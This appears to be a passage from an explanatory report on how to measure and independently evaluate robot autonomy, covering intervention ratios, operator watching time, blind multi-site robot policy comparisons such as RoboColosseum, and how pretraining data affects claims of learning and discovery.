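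*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) adds two other scales, for the complexity of the mission and of the environment. It illustrates the need for them with a washing machine, which needs no help during a cycle but does a simple job in a simple environment. A robot that needs occasional help to search a collapsed building may be far more capable.

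One measure of a robot's independence from people is the time they spend intervening, divided by the length of the mission. If an operator takes over a home robot ten times in an hour, for six seconds each time, the ratio is only 1.7%. But if every takeover prevented a failure that would have ended the job, the robot could work alone for only about six minutes on average. A report should therefore give the number of interventions as well as their total length.

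The report should also include how long someone was watching the robot, because an operator who watches for a whole hour can't do much else, even if they never touch the controls. Huang and colleagues suggest that evaluators could divide human interaction into time spent controlling the robot, monitoring it and gathering sensor data.

A short period without interventions, like a short run of successes, is weak evidence of autonomous competence. If interventions happen at a constant average rate, then after ten hours without one, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate is still about 0.3 an hour, or one every 3.3 hours.

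An opinion article in eVTOL News, a publication about electric aircraft, objects to autonomy scales in general, arguing that a system either performs a particular task autonomously or has supervision. This rule is useful for a single run of a well-defined task. But for a month of housework, a robot's owner would learn more from the share of jobs it finished unsupervised than from a yes or no.

The NIST framework, like Gao and colleagues' definition of autonomy, describes how a system operates, not how it acquired its abilities. The framework's developers left open whether their own definition should include learning as a basic capability.

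### Tests by people outside the lab

Developers can unintentionally favour their own robots in many ways, such as by choosing the objects or deciding that a run "didn't count". Since 2025, several projects have tried to reduce this problem by testing different developers' policies on real robots under shared rules.

*RoboArena* (2025) uses a network of evaluators in different places, who choose their own tasks. Each evaluator runs two policies one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which is which, then judges which did better. According to Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, its first study included 612 comparisons at seven academic institutions. These comparisons rank policies well but may not measure competence well, since the better of two policies may still fail most of the time.

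*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), from the company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, runs many policies on the same set of real tasks, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). *RoboDojo* (2026) requires developers to submit a policy or connect it remotely. Its official system tests each policy on three kinds of robot and on hidden layouts, which make it harder to prepare for the exact test. To appear on the public leaderboard, developers must release the tested model so others can check the result.

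*RoboColosseum* is a much larger project, whose evaluators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models on tasks that the models hadn't specifically trained for. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its runs in any task category. The success rate fell from 30.7% on the tasks people rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest.

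In a separate part of the study, the researchers trained the five vision-language-action models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 84% of runs on a single-armed robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one. All five models scored 0% on a humanoid. The two parts of the study used different tasks, so the gap between 13% and 93.6% doesn't show how much the demonstrations helped. The researchers also recorded the demonstrations with the same robot and in the same place as the test, which favours a policy that learns the details of one setting.

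A test can be blind without being fully independent. Several of *RoboColosseum*'s authors also built MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score of the five vision-language-action models in all six categories of untrained tasks. The evaluators couldn't knowingly favour it, but on two of the robots, all five models had trained on data collected for MolmoAct2, and that data may have suited MolmoAct2 best.

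### Can anyone account for internet-scale training?

General AI models did about as well as the specialised robot models in *RoboColosseum*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated ability on one robot arm, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on two other robots. Nobody could list everything in a general model's training data that might have helped it open a drawer. A critic could reasonably object that there is little point in demanding a full account of that data if nobody can give one.

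The objection doesn't matter for a claim that the robot acts without help, because the evaluator can count successes and interventions without knowing anything about the training data.

For a claim about learning, researchers can measure how much pretraining helped without knowing what was in it. Dong and colleagues did this by also training EXPO-FT from a randomly initialised model. This takes a lot of compute for a very large model, and it may be uninformative if the randomly initialised model never succeeds. A less demanding option is to name the pretrained model and list everything added afterwards. Other researchers who start from the same model can then make a fair comparison, even without knowing exactly what it was trained on.

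The objection is much stronger against claims of discovery. If nobody can search the training data, nobody can show that a strategy wasn't in it. Developers can still make the narrower claim that the strategy wasn't in the task demonstrations or corrections, if they have checked both.

Evaluators can also test the robot on an object that didn't exist when the model was trained. They could build a latch with an unusual mechanism, keep it secret until the test and give the robot no demonstrations. If the robot opens the latch, it can't have copied a recording of it. It may have seen similar ones, though, so what the result shows would still depend partly on how unusual the mechanism was.
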